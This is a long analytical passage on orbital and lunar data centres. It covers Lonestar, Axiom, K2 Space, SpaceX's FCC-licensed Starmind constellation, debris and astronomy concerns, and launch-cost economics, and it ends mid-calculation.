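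Data speed is a much tighter limit. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from the Moon arrives about 490,000 times weaker than one from a satellite 550 km overhead, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. To overcome this, NASA used a laser link in 2013 that carried 622 megabits per second from lunar orbit to Earth and 20 megabits per second in the other direction. At those speeds, downloading the 8 terabytes on a drive like Freedom's would take 29 hours, and filling it would take 37 days. Lonestar could load most of the data before launch, but the customer would still need to send updates. Downloading ten petabytes, which a large company might well hold, would take four years.

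The Moon is therefore suited to small collections of records that rarely change and would be terrible to lose, such as land registries. But a lunar backup is needed only if every copy on Earth is lost, and a Florida agency worried about hurricanes can keep a second copy in Ohio. A catastrophe that destroyed data centers on several continents would probably also leave no working ground station to retrieve the lunar copy, and few people who still cared about land titles.

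War and cyberattacks are better reasons to store backups off Earth. Attackers who break into a network often try to destroy the backups before demanding a ransom, and Lonestar promises to keep its copies on a network separated from the internet. Tapes in a locked vault offer the same protection far more cheaply, though somebody can bomb or seize the vault. Several countries have shown they can shoot down a satellite in LEO, and the Moon is well out of range of those weapons, but the ground stations can still be attacked. In February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite internet network by breaking into its ground systems, without damaging the satellite.

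Lonestar and Axiom also sell legal control of data, which they call sovereignty. Axiom Space's *Orbital Data Centers* says the company's network "operates beyond national jurisdictions". This is wrong, or at least badly misleading. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Data that a European government stored on an American satellite would therefore be as subject to US law as data on a server in Virginia.

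A country could register its own satellite, and its law would then apply to the data on board. An easier option is to do as Estonia does and keep copies of important government databases in another country. Estonia's copies are in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the site protections like those of an embassy.

Encryption protects data more than location does. If customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, Lonestar can hand over only scrambled data. Key escrow weakens that protection if the same company holds both the files and the keys, so a careful customer would store them with different companies or split each key in two.

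### Axiom's computers on the space station and in free flight

Axiom sells computing mainly to operators of other spacecraft. Its hardware runs ordinary cloud software close to where satellites and astronauts collect data, which is the easiest use of orbital computing to justify.

Axiom Space's work on orbital computing started on the International Space Station in 2022 with an Amazon Snowcone, a rugged portable computer weighing about 2 kg. A larger prototype, AxDCU-1, went up on a SpaceX cargo flight on 24 August 2025, according to Linuxiac's *Axiom Space and Red Hat Bring Data Centers to Low Earth Orbit*. It runs Red Hat software that copes with a patchy connection by downloading only the changed parts of an update and recovering from faults by itself. Researchers hope that processing data on board will speed up their experiments, according to TechRadar's *One small step for servers, one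 giant leap for Axiom Space*.

On 11 January 2026, Axiom's first two computing nodes outside the station launched with a group of laser relay satellites from the Canadian company Kepler Communications. Axiom calls them the first dedicated data center nodes in low Earth orbit, although Zhejiang Lab's 12 computing satellites had been in orbit for eight months by then, and Starcloud's for two.

Axiom says the nodes' laser links run at 2.5 gigabytes (20 gigabits) per second. It probably means 2.5 gigabits, because it also says the links are compatible with the US Space Development Agency's standard for military satellites, which specifies that speed. A 2.5-gigabit link could not keep up with the busiest imaging satellites, which average about 4.6 gigabits per second. At that speed, the node would be most useful to satellites that produce less data or have already discarded most of it.

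Axiom Space named national security, commercial and international users as the market for the two nodes. The services it offers them include detecting cyberattacks on satellites without help from the ground. It is hard to tell how many such customers are paying. A Texas Space Commission grant covers some of the development, reimbursing Axiom for work that includes connecting the nodes to faster networks by August 2027.

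Axiom Space (2025) announced plans to install a node with a laser link on the ISS in 2027. Phison and Microchip, which supplied the drive and processor for Lonestar's Freedom, are also providing hardware for the node. Astronauts can replace broken parts in a computer on the station, which is a big advantage over every satellite in the earlier sections. But NASA has planned to retire the ISS around 2030, so the node might spend only three years there. Axiom would then need its own station, which it has not yet launched.

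### What a cheaper rocket would change

Starship's launch price would make little difference for payloads this small. The table compares Falcon 9 prices with the $1,500 per kilogram that SpaceX might charge outsiders for Starship. The storage payload is assumed to weigh 10 kg. The node masses are based on assumed power outputs of 15 watts per kilogram for the small node (as on China's Chenguang-1) and 50 watts per kilogram for the large one.

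| Payload | Mass | Launch at Falcon 9 prices | Launch at $1,500 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage payload | 10 kg | $65,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 kW computing node | 67 kg | $440,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 MW of computing | 20 tonnes | $78 million | $30 million |

Lonestar would save $50,000 on a storage payload, less than one engineer's yearly salary. The saving on a node would be $340,000, but the node could earn that quickly if customers paid what Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, expects. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour on the ground and satellite operators pay 100 times as much, the bottom of his range, one chip would bring in $1.75 million a year. That would cover the Falcon 9 launch in three months, but only if the chip were fully booked, and finding enough customers for that is the harder part.

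Free launch would help Lonestar's lunar satellites somewhat more. Sidus's satellites have weighed about 100 kg, and a rideshare to LEO for one of them costs about $650,000. If the trip to the Moon cost five times as much, launch would add $3.25 million to the $20 million for each satellite, and free launch would cut the total by 14%.

Rockets are a larger part of the cost of landing on the Moon. Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* described Athena's flight as a $62.5 million mission for NASA, which is less than the $67 million list price of a Falcon 9 in 2022. Intuitive Machines therefore needed other paying customers, and a cheap rocket would have helped it a lot. Even so, Astrobotic, another lander company, has advertised a price of $1.2 million per kilogram to the surface. If half of that went to the rocket, delivering a one-kilogram drive would still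 cost $600,000 with a free rocket, and the lander might tip over.

Axiom's plan to grow from kilowatts to megawatts after 2030 would change its business the most. Launching a data center of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, and Axiom would face the same problems as Starcloud, including having to buy Starship flights from a competitor.

Cheap launch could also hurt both companies by making their services easy to copy. If SpaceX put an 8-terabyte drive in the replacement for each of its roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites, it would have about 80 petabytes of storage connected by laser, and the drive would add perhaps a kilogram to each satellite. Lonestar could still offer storage farther from Earth, and Axiom could still offer repairs by astronauts, but neither has yet shown that customers will pay much for these advantages.

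## K2 Space: large satellites built for cheap heavy launch

K2 Space has built its whole business around cheaper rockets, which would save Lonestar very little. The company, based in Torrance, California, makes satellite buses, the bodies that give a payload its power, cooling, pointing and propulsion. It doesn't run a data center or sell computing time, but it competes with SpaceX because an orbital data center is in effect a very powerful bus with computers on board. A cloud company with chips and customers but no spacecraft could buy a bus from K2 instead of going to SpaceX or designing its own.

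### The case for a heavy satellite

Engineers usually spend a lot to make satellites light. How much is worth spending depends on the launch price, because removing a kilogram saves only the cost of launching it. If a carbon fiber part weighs a kilogram less than an aluminum one and costs $10,000 more, choosing carbon fiber saves $8,500 at the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to orbit. At about $3,900, the price per kilogram of a full Falcon 9, it loses $6,100.

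A looser weight limit can also save money by letting designers use thicker metal instead of testing how thin it can safely be, put shielding around ordinary electronics, and carry spare parts. Brothers Karan and Neel Kunjur founded K2 on this idea in 2022, when most of the industry was making satellites smaller. K2 buys commercial parts where there are plenty of reliable suppliers, according to the space news site Payload, and makes most of the rest itself. Karan Kunjur, the chief executive, described the supply chain as "85 percent vertically integrated" in Washington Technology's *K2 Space fetches $500M for its move to mass production* (2026).

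K2 has one model in orbit, which it calls Mega, and is developing a larger one, Giga. K2 Space publishes most of these specifications itself:

| | Mega | Giga |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 kW, with a 30 kW peak for the payload | 110 kW |
| Payload capacity | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Payload deck | 3 by 2.7 meters | 6.2 by 6.2 meters |
| Cooling | No figure given | "30 kW+" |
| Target price | $15 million | None given |
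| First launch | March 2026 | Second half of 2028 |

K2 Space's *Build Bigger* compares Mega's 20 kW with 2 kW for other satellites built for constellations. The comparison favors Mega because it leaves out large communications satellites in high orbits, which often generate 10 to 20 kW. Viasat's ViaSat-3 generates more than 30 kW. But those satellites typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rack of current AI servers needs 100 to 120 kW, so a Mega could power about a fifth of a rack, or 16 H100s. A Giga could power roughly a whole rack if it could keep the rack cool.

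K2 also advertises ten Megas per launch. The first Mega weighs 2 tonnes, so ten like it would weigh 20 tonnes, too much for a Falcon 9 that lands its booster. If each carried the full 3-tonne payload, the payloads alone would weigh 30 tonnes. K2 designed Giga for Starship and New Glenn, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Series C Funding Earmarked for New Class of High-Capability Satellites*.

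### Gravitas

K2 launched its first Mega satellite, Gravitas, on a Falcon 9 rideshare on 30 March 2026. It weighs about 2 tonnes and measures 40 meters across with its solar panels open, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch 119 payloads on smallsat rideshare mission from California* (2026). It carries 12 payloads for several customers, including the Defense Department, but K2 has not disclosed what they are. Some may be computers, but K2 launched Gravitas mainly to test the bus and its engine. TechCrunch's headline, *K2 to launch its first high-powered satellite for space compute*, made it sound like a data center.

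The engine is a Hall-effect thruster, which uses electric and magnetic fields to expel charged krypton gas. It pushes very gently but needs much less propellant than a chemical engine. A rocket can therefore release several satellites in a low orbit, to which it can carry the most weight, and let them climb the rest of the way themselves. K2 Space expected a Mega to climb from LEO to medium Earth orbit (MEO), which lies between about 2,000 and 36,000 km, in less than 90 days. The thruster uses 20 kW, as much power as the satellite was designed to produce.

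Gravitas had reached MEO by August, according to Breaking Defense's *K2 tapped to host Space Force satellite laser links tests* (2026). Kleiner Perkins, which led K2's latest funding round, declared the mission a success in *K2 Space* (2026). Neither account gives the power measured in orbit or mentions any faults, and an investor would have little reason to mention faults. The climb is better evidence than the investor's statement, because Gravitas could not have finished it within about four months unless its panels and thruster worked reasonably well, though it might have done so on less than 20 kW.

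The US government paid for a large part of the Gravitas mission, although Breaking Defense called it self-funded. SpaceNews' *K2 Space lands $30 million military contract for mega satellite mission* reports that the Space Force agreement behind the mission was worth $60 million, of which $30 million was government money.

K2's next mission, Trinity, will put three satellites into three different orbits. K2 has booked a Falcon 9 for it, according to Particle.news' *K2 Space Books 2027 SpaceX Launch for Three-Orbit Trinity Demonstration*. Breaking Defense reported a February 2027 launch date, while Payload's *K2 Space Raises $500M Series D at $6.8B Valuation* reported the second quarter.

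### Who is paying

K2 raised $500 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $6.8 billion, more than double that of December 2025. The company says it has raised over $1 billion in total, but its announced rounds add up to about $930 million, so the larger figure probably includes other money, such as loans or government funds. By either figure, K2 has raised at least twice as much as Starcloud.

K2 also says it has signed more than $1 billion in contracts, mostly for communications and defense:

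- In March 2026 the satellite operator SES ordered about 30 satellites for meoSphere, a communications network in MEO that it plans to expand to 100.
- In May the defense company Anduril chose K2 to supply buses for a test of space-based missile interceptors, part of the Golden Dome missile defense program.
- In June K2 won a place in a Space Force program for communications satellites that resist jamming.
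- In July the Space Force awarded K2 $22.9 million to test laser links on two of its satellites.

At K2's target price, 30 satellites for SES would cost $450 million, nearly all of the roughly $500 million in contracts that K2 signed between December and July. In *K2 Space Wins First Program Of Record As PTS-G Bus Provider*, Machi reports that the June order is for a single spacecraft and names the customer as SES's defense business, while Breaking Defense named Viasat. The two are easy to mix up because Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, gave contracts to both Viasat and Intelsat General, which belongs to SES.

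None of these customers ordered an orbital data center. In December 2025, Karan Kunjur distinguished that month's funding round from the excitement about orbital data centers, according to TBPN Digest's *K2 Space raises $250M at $3B valuation* (2025). By July, after SpaceX had bought xAI and sold shares to the public, he was telling Payload that "we intend to be first movers on orbital compute". Neel Kunjur, the chief technology officer, called Giga "the foundational platform for deploying massive amounts of compute on orbit". K2 had also listed AI computing among Giga's uses in December, so its plans may have changed less than its sales pitch. Kleiner Perkins was more cautious than either brother and wrote that Giga would bring computing to orbit "eventually".

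### Why heavy satellites suit data centers badly

Gravitas's specific power is easy to calculate:

20,000 W ÷ 2,000 kg = 10 W/kg

That is good for a communications satellite. ViaSat-3 weighs about 6 tonnes, so it manages roughly half as much. But it is poor for a data center:

| Satellite | Mass | Power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitas | 2 tonnes | 20 kW | 10 |
| Chenguang-1 | 0.4 tonnes | 6 kW | 15 |
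| Starlink V3 (estimated) | 2 tonnes | 100 kW | 50 |
| Starcloud-3 (planned) | 3 tonnes | 200 kW | 67 |

If van Berkel's estimate is right, SpaceX's newest internet satellite, the Starlink V3, weighs the same as Gravitas but generates five times as much power. At Gravitas's 10 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 100,000 tonnes and take 1,000 Starship flights to launch, compared with 200 at the V3's ratio.

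If SpaceX charged outsiders $1,500 per kilogram for Starship, launching satellites like Gravitas would cost $150 million per megawatt. At $185 per kilogram, SpaceX's target for its own cost, launch would still cost $18.5 million per megawatt. That is more than the $12 million to $15 million that Johnston, of Starcloud, gave as the cost of everything around the chips in an American data center.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to K2, which built Gravitas to climb to MEO and survive the strong radiation there. A data center in LEO would need less propellant and shielding. Giga should also produce more watts per kilogram because it is larger. K2 lists no total mass for it, but to reach 50 watts per kilogram, a 110 kW Giga would have to weigh 2.2 tonnes, including its computers. A single 1.36-tonne rack of Nvidia servers would leave 840 kg, which is almost certainly too little for the solar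 panels, radiators, four thrusters and a frame strong enough to carry 15 tonnes.

Cooling is another problem. K2 lists Giga's cooling capacity as "30 kW+", which is less than a third of the satellite's power unless the actual capacity is well above 30 kW. This makes sense for a communications satellite, which transmits part of its power as radio waves, and for thrusters, whose exhaust carries energy away. But with 30 kW of cooling, Giga could support only about 24 H100s running continuously.

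A customer could add radiators as part of the payload. To shed another 70 kW, radiators like the space station's would weigh 5.4 tonnes, while the design Starcloud is testing would weigh about 540 kg. Both would fit within Giga's 15 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, the heavier radiators would cost about $7.3 million more to launch, so they would have to be at least that much cheaper to make to be worth using. At $185 per kilogram, the difference would be $0.9 million. K2's approach therefore works much better at the launch cost SpaceX hopes to reach than at a price it might charge its rivals.

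The price of the bus is an even bigger obstacle than its weight. At $15 million for 20 kW, a Mega costs $750 million per megawatt, not counting launch, which is at least 50 times Johnston's figure for the ground. Its 16 H100s would earn about $280,000 a year if each rented for $2 an hour, or $2.8 million over the ten years K2 expects a satellite to last. To match Johnston's figure, a Giga and its launch would together have to cost less than about $1.65 million, roughly a ninth of the price K2 wants for the much smaller Mega.

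Johnston expects customers who need computing next to a sensor to pay 100 times the normal price. At that price, the same 16 chips would earn $28 million a year when fully booked, which would cover the bus and a $13 million rideshare launch in about a year. K2 already has customers like this, since missile tracking satellites have to find a small hot object in many images within seconds.

### K2 against SpaceX

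K2's factory can make at most 100 satellites a year, according to Payload. One hundred Megas would supply 2 megawatts. If van Berkel's estimate is right, the 26 Starlink V3s on a single Starship flight supply more, about 2.6 megawatts. One hundred Gigas would supply 11 megawatts, but it is doubtful that K2 could build that many a year in the same factory, given their size.

K2 is also a long way from making 100 satellites a year. According to TBPN Digest, it planned in December 2025 to produce 10 in 2026 and 30 in 2027, but Gravitas is the only Mega it has flown. SpaceX has put 52 V3s in orbit since late September and launches thousands of smaller Starlinks every year.

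K2 depends less on SpaceX than Starcloud does, because K2's customers can choose their rocket. It gains if Starship, New Glenn or any other large rocket becomes cheap. At $3,900 per kilogram, launching a 2-tonne Mega costs $7.8 million, about a third of the combined price of satellite and launch. At $1,500, launch would cost $3 million and the total would fall by a fifth. For now, K2 relies mainly on SpaceX to reach orbit. The end of Falcon 9 bookings after 2028 is a difficulty for K2 because its customers plan to start deploying their constellations that year.

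K2's best opportunity in computing is to supply companies that don't want to depend on SpaceX. Nvidia sells a computer for orbital data centers, Kyber Galaxy, but leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling to others, so it needs partners like K2. SpaceX helped design the computer for Starmind, but Nvidia could also sell it for other companies' satellites, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). One version is comparable to a 72-processor rack and another to a four-processor server. If the large version needs about 120 kW and the small one uses the same power per processor, the small one needs about 7 kW, which a Mega could supply.

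The most obvious buyers for K2's satellites have already made other arrangements. Blue Origin and Starcloud design their own satellites, and Google hired Planet to build its prototype. Google might still need a bigger bus for the rack-sized satellites it plans to launch on New Glenn in 2029. K2's Giga is due around then, and CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, invested in K2 this year. Microsoft has no satellite maker of its own, but its president doubts that data centers will move to orbit.

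K2 will also have competition for any orders. Muon Space, another American satellite maker, plans to deliver a 20-to-100 kW bus for orbital data centers in 2028, according to Via Satellite's *Muon Space Debuts High-Power ‘Ultra’ Satellite Designed for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company says it has discussed the requirements with large cloud companies. Muon's earlier model supplies only 4 kW, so K2 has more experience with high power. K2 can also wait for the market to develop, because SES and the Pentagon are paying it to build large satellites whether or not orbital computing becomes profitable.

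## Licences, debris and competition for the same orbits

SpaceX is the first company with US permission to build a constellation of orbital data centers, but the permission alone adds little to its lead. It gives SpaceX no exclusive right to any orbit, and SpaceX applied only five days before Starcloud and seven weeks before Blue Origin. SpaceX would gain much more by using its rockets to fill the best orbits first.

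### What the FCC approved

On 25 November 2026, the FCC authorized up to a million Starmind satellites at 500 to 1,002 km, with conditions. The license covers six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris in the two bands below 600 km. Before SpaceX can use the other four, which start at 686 km or higher, it has to submit a final debris plan and get its license modified.

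Those four bands may hold most of the constellation. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gave a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 km. SpaceX apparently added the lower bands later. If the layout above 600 km hasn't changed much, SpaceX can't yet launch most of its million satellites.

SpaceX had asked for no deadlines at all. The FCC set four:

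| By 25 November | Satellites working in their assigned orbits |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | The full constellation |

These deadlines are more generous than the FCC's usual rule, which would have required SpaceX to launch half the constellation by 2032 and the rest by 2035. SpaceX should easily meet the first of the more generous deadlines, but the second is already hard. At 200 Starship flights a year, it would have roughly 42,000 to 83,000 satellites in service after five years. Between 2038 and 2040, it would have to add 250,000 a year while replacing old ones.

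An operator that misses an FCC deadline usually keeps the satellites it has in orbit but loses the right to launch the rest. SpaceX therefore risked little by applying for permission to launch a million satellites.

The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX may use radio only to track and command satellites, as a backup to its lasers. If it causes harmful interference, it must stop transmitting until it fixes the problem. These limits largely address Viasat's objection, which assumed that all the satellites would transmit continuously.

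### The other American applications

| | SpaceX | Starcloud | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,000,000 | 88,000 | 51,600 |
| Altitude | 500 to 1,002 km | 600 to 850 km | 500 to 1,800 km |
| Applied in 2026 | 30 January | 4 February | 19 March |
| Accepted for review | 4 February | March | April |
| Status | Partly approved on 25 November | No approval by 25 November | No approval by 25 November |

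The FCC called the Starmind license the first American authorization of its kind, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), so it evidently had not approved Starcloud's or Blue Origin's application by then. SpaceX waited just under ten months for its decision. If the others wait as long, Starcloud's decision would come about now and Blue Origin's in mid-January 2027. A head start of a few weeks would hardly matter, because Starcloud expects its first Starship launch in 2029 or 2030 and New Glenn is still grounded.

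The 600 km threshold could hurt SpaceX's rivals more than the wait does. All of Starcloud's planned orbits are at or above it, so if the FCC treats the company as it treated SpaceX, Starcloud will need an approved debris plan before it can launch any of its 88,000 satellites. Blue Origin has asked the FCC to accept its application without a finished plan. SpaceX can start with orbits below 600 km while it works on its debris plan.

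### International filings and China's 200,000 satellites

The FCC's permission applies only under American law. Radio signals cross borders, so governments also register satellite networks with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A company can't file for itself, so its government sends the ITU the planned orbits and frequencies. The ITU publishes them, and networks filed later generally have to avoid interfering with those filed earlier.

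The operator then has seven years to put a first satellite into service. For most large constellations, it must then launch 10% of the satellites within two years, half within five and all within seven. The Starmind license has the same intervals, so the FCC seems to have borrowed the ITU's timetable.

Chinese organizations filed for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025, a month before SpaceX applied to the FCC. Most of them belong to two nearly identical constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. The filings don't commit anyone to pay for the satellites, and there is no sign that they would be data centers. If each weighed 400 kg, like Chenguang-1, together they would weigh 80,000 tonnes, and launching them would take at least 145 years at China's 2025 rate.

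A filing costs little and preserves a country's place in line, so it doesn't show that a project has funding. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021 on behalf of a startup, E-Space, which has since launched only a few test satellites.

Priority at the ITU also matters less for data centers than for internet satellites. The agency regulates frequencies up to 3,000 gigahertz, while the lasers that carry data between satellites operate at around 200,000 gigahertz. An orbital data center that uses radio only in emergencies could operate with low priority. No one assigns physical positions in low Earth orbit.

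### Two rings at each height

The projects are likely to get in one another's way because so many of their operators want constant sunlight. A dawn-dusk orbit provides it, but only two such orbits exist at any given altitude, because the altitude determines the tilt. The two orbits nearly coincide, and satellites travel around them in opposite directions.

An internet constellation can spread over dozens of orbital planes, but a data center company that wants constant sunlight has to stack its rings at slightly different heights. The layout SpaceX gave in March would put 22 rings between 707 and 744 km, less than 2 km apart, with 11,131 satellites in each. A ring at that height is about 44,600 km around, so the satellites in it would be about 4 km apart. A second stack of 22 rings would sit just below 1,002 km.

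The two stacks would hold half the constellation. The other satellites would use orbits tilted by about 30 degrees and pass through Earth's shadow on every revolution. SpaceX may have accepted this because half a million satellites would already crowd the sunlit orbits.

Starcloud, Blue Origin and the Beijing institute have also proposed using heights between 707 and 744 km. Google's example cluster would be lower, at 650 km. It would be 2 km long, so it could hardly fly in a ring with a SpaceX satellite every 4 km.

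Companies could share a ring if their satellites all orbited in the same direction, because neighboring satellites would drift past one another slowly. Satellites orbiting in opposite directions at the same height would meet almost head-on above the equator, at about 15 km per second. The first company to fill a ring therefore decides, in practice, which direction satellites orbit in it and how much room is left. This is the best argument that SpaceX's lead in launch could give it lasting control of the orbits.

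SpaceX says there is plenty of room because the constellation would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, counting a tube 1 km wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is right, but most of that space is of no use to a company looking for constant sunlight. The percentage is also a poor measure of collision risk, because objects there move at more than 7 km per second on crossing paths.

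Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX has no right to particular orbits. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed such a right, and objected to a condition that would apply to it alone. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would restrict other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlinks without significantly limiting anyone's launch times.

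SpaceX also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the constellation both unlikely to be built and a threat to competition. But even 100,000 satellites would fill the most useful rings.

The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites, according to Boucher (2026) in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*. The RADARSAT satellites use a dawn-dusk orbit at about 600 km because their radars also need a lot of power.

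### Why height matters for debris

At 500 km, air drag brings a dead satellite down within a few years. At 800 km the air is tens of times thinner, and an ordinary satellite takes many decades to fall, often more than a century. These times vary with the Sun's activity, which heats and expands the upper atmosphere.

Data center satellites would fall out of orbit faster than most satellites because their panels are large for their weight. Starcloud's satellites would have perhaps ten times as much area per kilogram as an ordinary satellite. One that failed at 850 km would still probably take more than a decade to come down, and dense fragments from a collision would stay up far longer.

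Drag and shadow are also reasons to fly higher. A working satellite with big panels has to burn propellant constantly to stay at 500 km, and it passes through Earth's shadow during more of the year than one at 1,000 km.

The FCC normally requires satellites in LEO to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their missions. SpaceX asked for a waiver to move some of its higher satellites to disposal orbits around Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred the request, and GeekRadar notes that SpaceX will have to justify any alternative to reentry before it launches the satellites involved.

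Sending satellites into orbit around the Sun would be expensive. Lowering one from 1,000 km to about 300 km, where drag soon brings it down, means changing its speed by about 0.4 km per second. Escaping from Earth in a slow spiral takes a change of about 7 km per second. With electric thrusters like those on current Starlinks, the propellant would be roughly a quarter of the satellite's weight, compared with less than 2% for reentry. The extra weight would raise the launch cost per watt.

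The advantage is that the satellites wouldn't burn up in the atmosphere. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year, at 1.2 to 2.4 tonnes each, would mean burning up 240,000 to 480,000 tonnes of old ones, compared with perhaps 15,000 tonnes a year from meteoroids. SpaceX pointed to European Space Agency studies that found the effect of reentering satellites negligible, and to a federal appeals court that let the FCC rely on them. But the studies predate any plan on this scale. SpaceX has promised to start with far fewer satellites and measure the effects before adding more.

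On collisions, SpaceX said its competitors had assumed unreasonably high failure rates, and that its fleet of more than 10,000 had only one inactive satellite in orbit. However, Starlinks fly low enough that drag has already removed many of those that failed. If one Starmind satellite in a thousand failed before it could lower its orbit, launching 200,000 a year would add 200 dead satellites a year, and those near 1,000 km would stay in orbit for decades at least.

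The fear is a chain reaction in which fragments from one collision hit other satellites and create more fragments. The astrophysicist Adam Becker raised it on the day of the approval, though he also called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy" that would never happen (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*).

The FCC was already cautious about altitudes above 600 km. In January 2026 it approved more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on 14,988 that SpaceX wanted to fly above that altitude, according to SatNews (2026). For Starmind, SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach.

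### What astronomers would see

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) gives the most alarming figures about the night sky. They are for 5-gigawatt structures orbiting at about 500 km, each with a solar array 4 km on a side, as in Starcloud's original design. Marcy assumed panels that convert 25% of sunlight, which gives an area of about 15 square kilometers, and estimated the brightness by scaling up from a current Starlink satellite, which has 105 square meters of panels.

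Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers are brighter, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are at about magnitude 6. If brightness rises in proportion to area, the increase is

2.5 × log₁₀(15,000,000 ÷ 105) = 12.9 magnitudes

Starlink satellites appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5, so the structures would shine at about magnitude −7 to −5.5, several times brighter than Venus. They would look almost as wide as the Moon and be visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise. The brightness estimate assumes that their builders would dim them as carefully as SpaceX dims Starlinks.

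Marcy also wrote in the summary that the structures would block stars for "minutes at a time", but the main text gives several seconds. Even several seconds is an overestimate in most cases, because a structure 4 km wide crosses its own width in about half a second at orbital speed.

Nobody has applied to launch anything this large, and Starcloud has postponed its own version indefinitely. The same method gives a rough estimate of how bright Starmind's satellites would be. The first ones are supposed to supply their computers with up to 150 kW, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). At 25% efficiency, that takes about 440 square meters of panels, four times as much as the Starlink satellite in Marcy's comparison. Allowing for the greater distance at 725 km, they would appear at about magnitude 5 to 6.5, and the brighter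 ones would be visible to the naked eye in a dark place.

SpaceX aims to keep them fainter than magnitude 7, the limit that several astronomical organizations recommend. To do so, it would have to make them up to six times dimmer than this estimate. The company says it is testing shades and ways to tilt the panels and radiators.

A magnitude 7 satellite is still very bright for a large telescope. With the layout from March, an observer under the sunlit rings at sunset would have about 78,000 satellites above the horizon, in a band running from north to south. By comparison, only a few thousand stars are visible to the naked eye at once. Height also matters, because the upper rings would take about two hours to set instead of 90 minutes, according to Marcy's geometry.

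The American Astronomical Society, which had asked the FCC to reject the application, objects that larger satellites in higher orbits would stay bright for longer. It is also worried about infrared telescopes. A radiator at 27 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, which some of these telescopes observe, and it glows all night whether or not it is in sunlight. SpaceX acknowledged the problem, said there were no widely accepted limits for it yet, and offered to help the National Science Foundation develop some. The society replied that nothing in SpaceX's response resolved the harm to taxpayer-funded telescopes.

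Astronomers have little legal power to limit the brightness of satellites. SpaceX argued that the FCC has no authority over how bright a satellite is, and that American environmental law does not apply to operations in space. The FCC had similarly said that its rules don't address the protection of optical astronomy, according to the American Institute of Physics, in the case of Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to light places on Earth at night with orbiting mirrors. Reflect Orbital's license does, however, include a commitment to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation. Magnitude 7 is therefore a voluntary target for SpaceX, and Blue Origin and Starcloud would break no general FCC rule by launching brighter satellites.

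## What launch price would make orbital computing pay

A license lets a company launch data centers, but to win customers on Earth they have to compete with data centers on the ground. Launch is the main expense that orbit adds. A satellite that supplies 1 kW weighs 1,000 kg divided by its specific power in watts per kilogram, so the launch bill, spread over the satellite's life, is

yearly launch cost per kW = price per kg × 1,000 ÷ (specific power × years of life)

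At 100 watts per kilogram and a five-year life, a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram comes to $2,000 per kilowatt per year, and a price of $200 per kilogram comes to $400. At 50 watts per kilogram, these annual costs double.

| Launch price per kg | Yearly cost per kW at 50 W/kg | Yearly cost per kW at 100 W/kg |
|---|---|---|
| $3,900 (full Falcon 9) | $15,600 | $7,800 |
| $1,500 (possible Starship price for outsiders) | $6,000 | $3,000 |
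| $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 | $800 | $400 |

A kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so $400 a year is equivalent to an electricity price of 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $2,000 to 23 cents. The formula makes orbit look slightly cheaper than it is, because an operator pays for launch up front but for electricity month by month. With interest at 10%, the $400 becomes about $530.

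### Google's path to $200 per kilogram

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used this calculation to ask at what price launch would cost about as much as the electricity it replaces. They used the example of SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and, judging by its panels, generates about 28 kW, or 49 watts per kilogram. At $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for a Falcon 9 that lands its booster, launching the satellite costs $14,700 per kilowatt a year. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810. They put electricity for American data centers at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year, based on 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour plus 9 to 40% for cooling and other overhead.

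At Starlink's ratio, launch would cost as much as the cheapest of that electricity at about $140 per kilogram, and as much as the most expensive at about $740. AI companies choose sites partly for their cheap power, so launch probably has to cost less than roughly $140 per kilogram for orbit to compete.

To project future prices, the Google team looked at how SpaceX's had fallen. By their reckoning, the price per kilogram dropped about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX had ever launched doubled. They started from the introduction of Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket before Starship, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched:

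price = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

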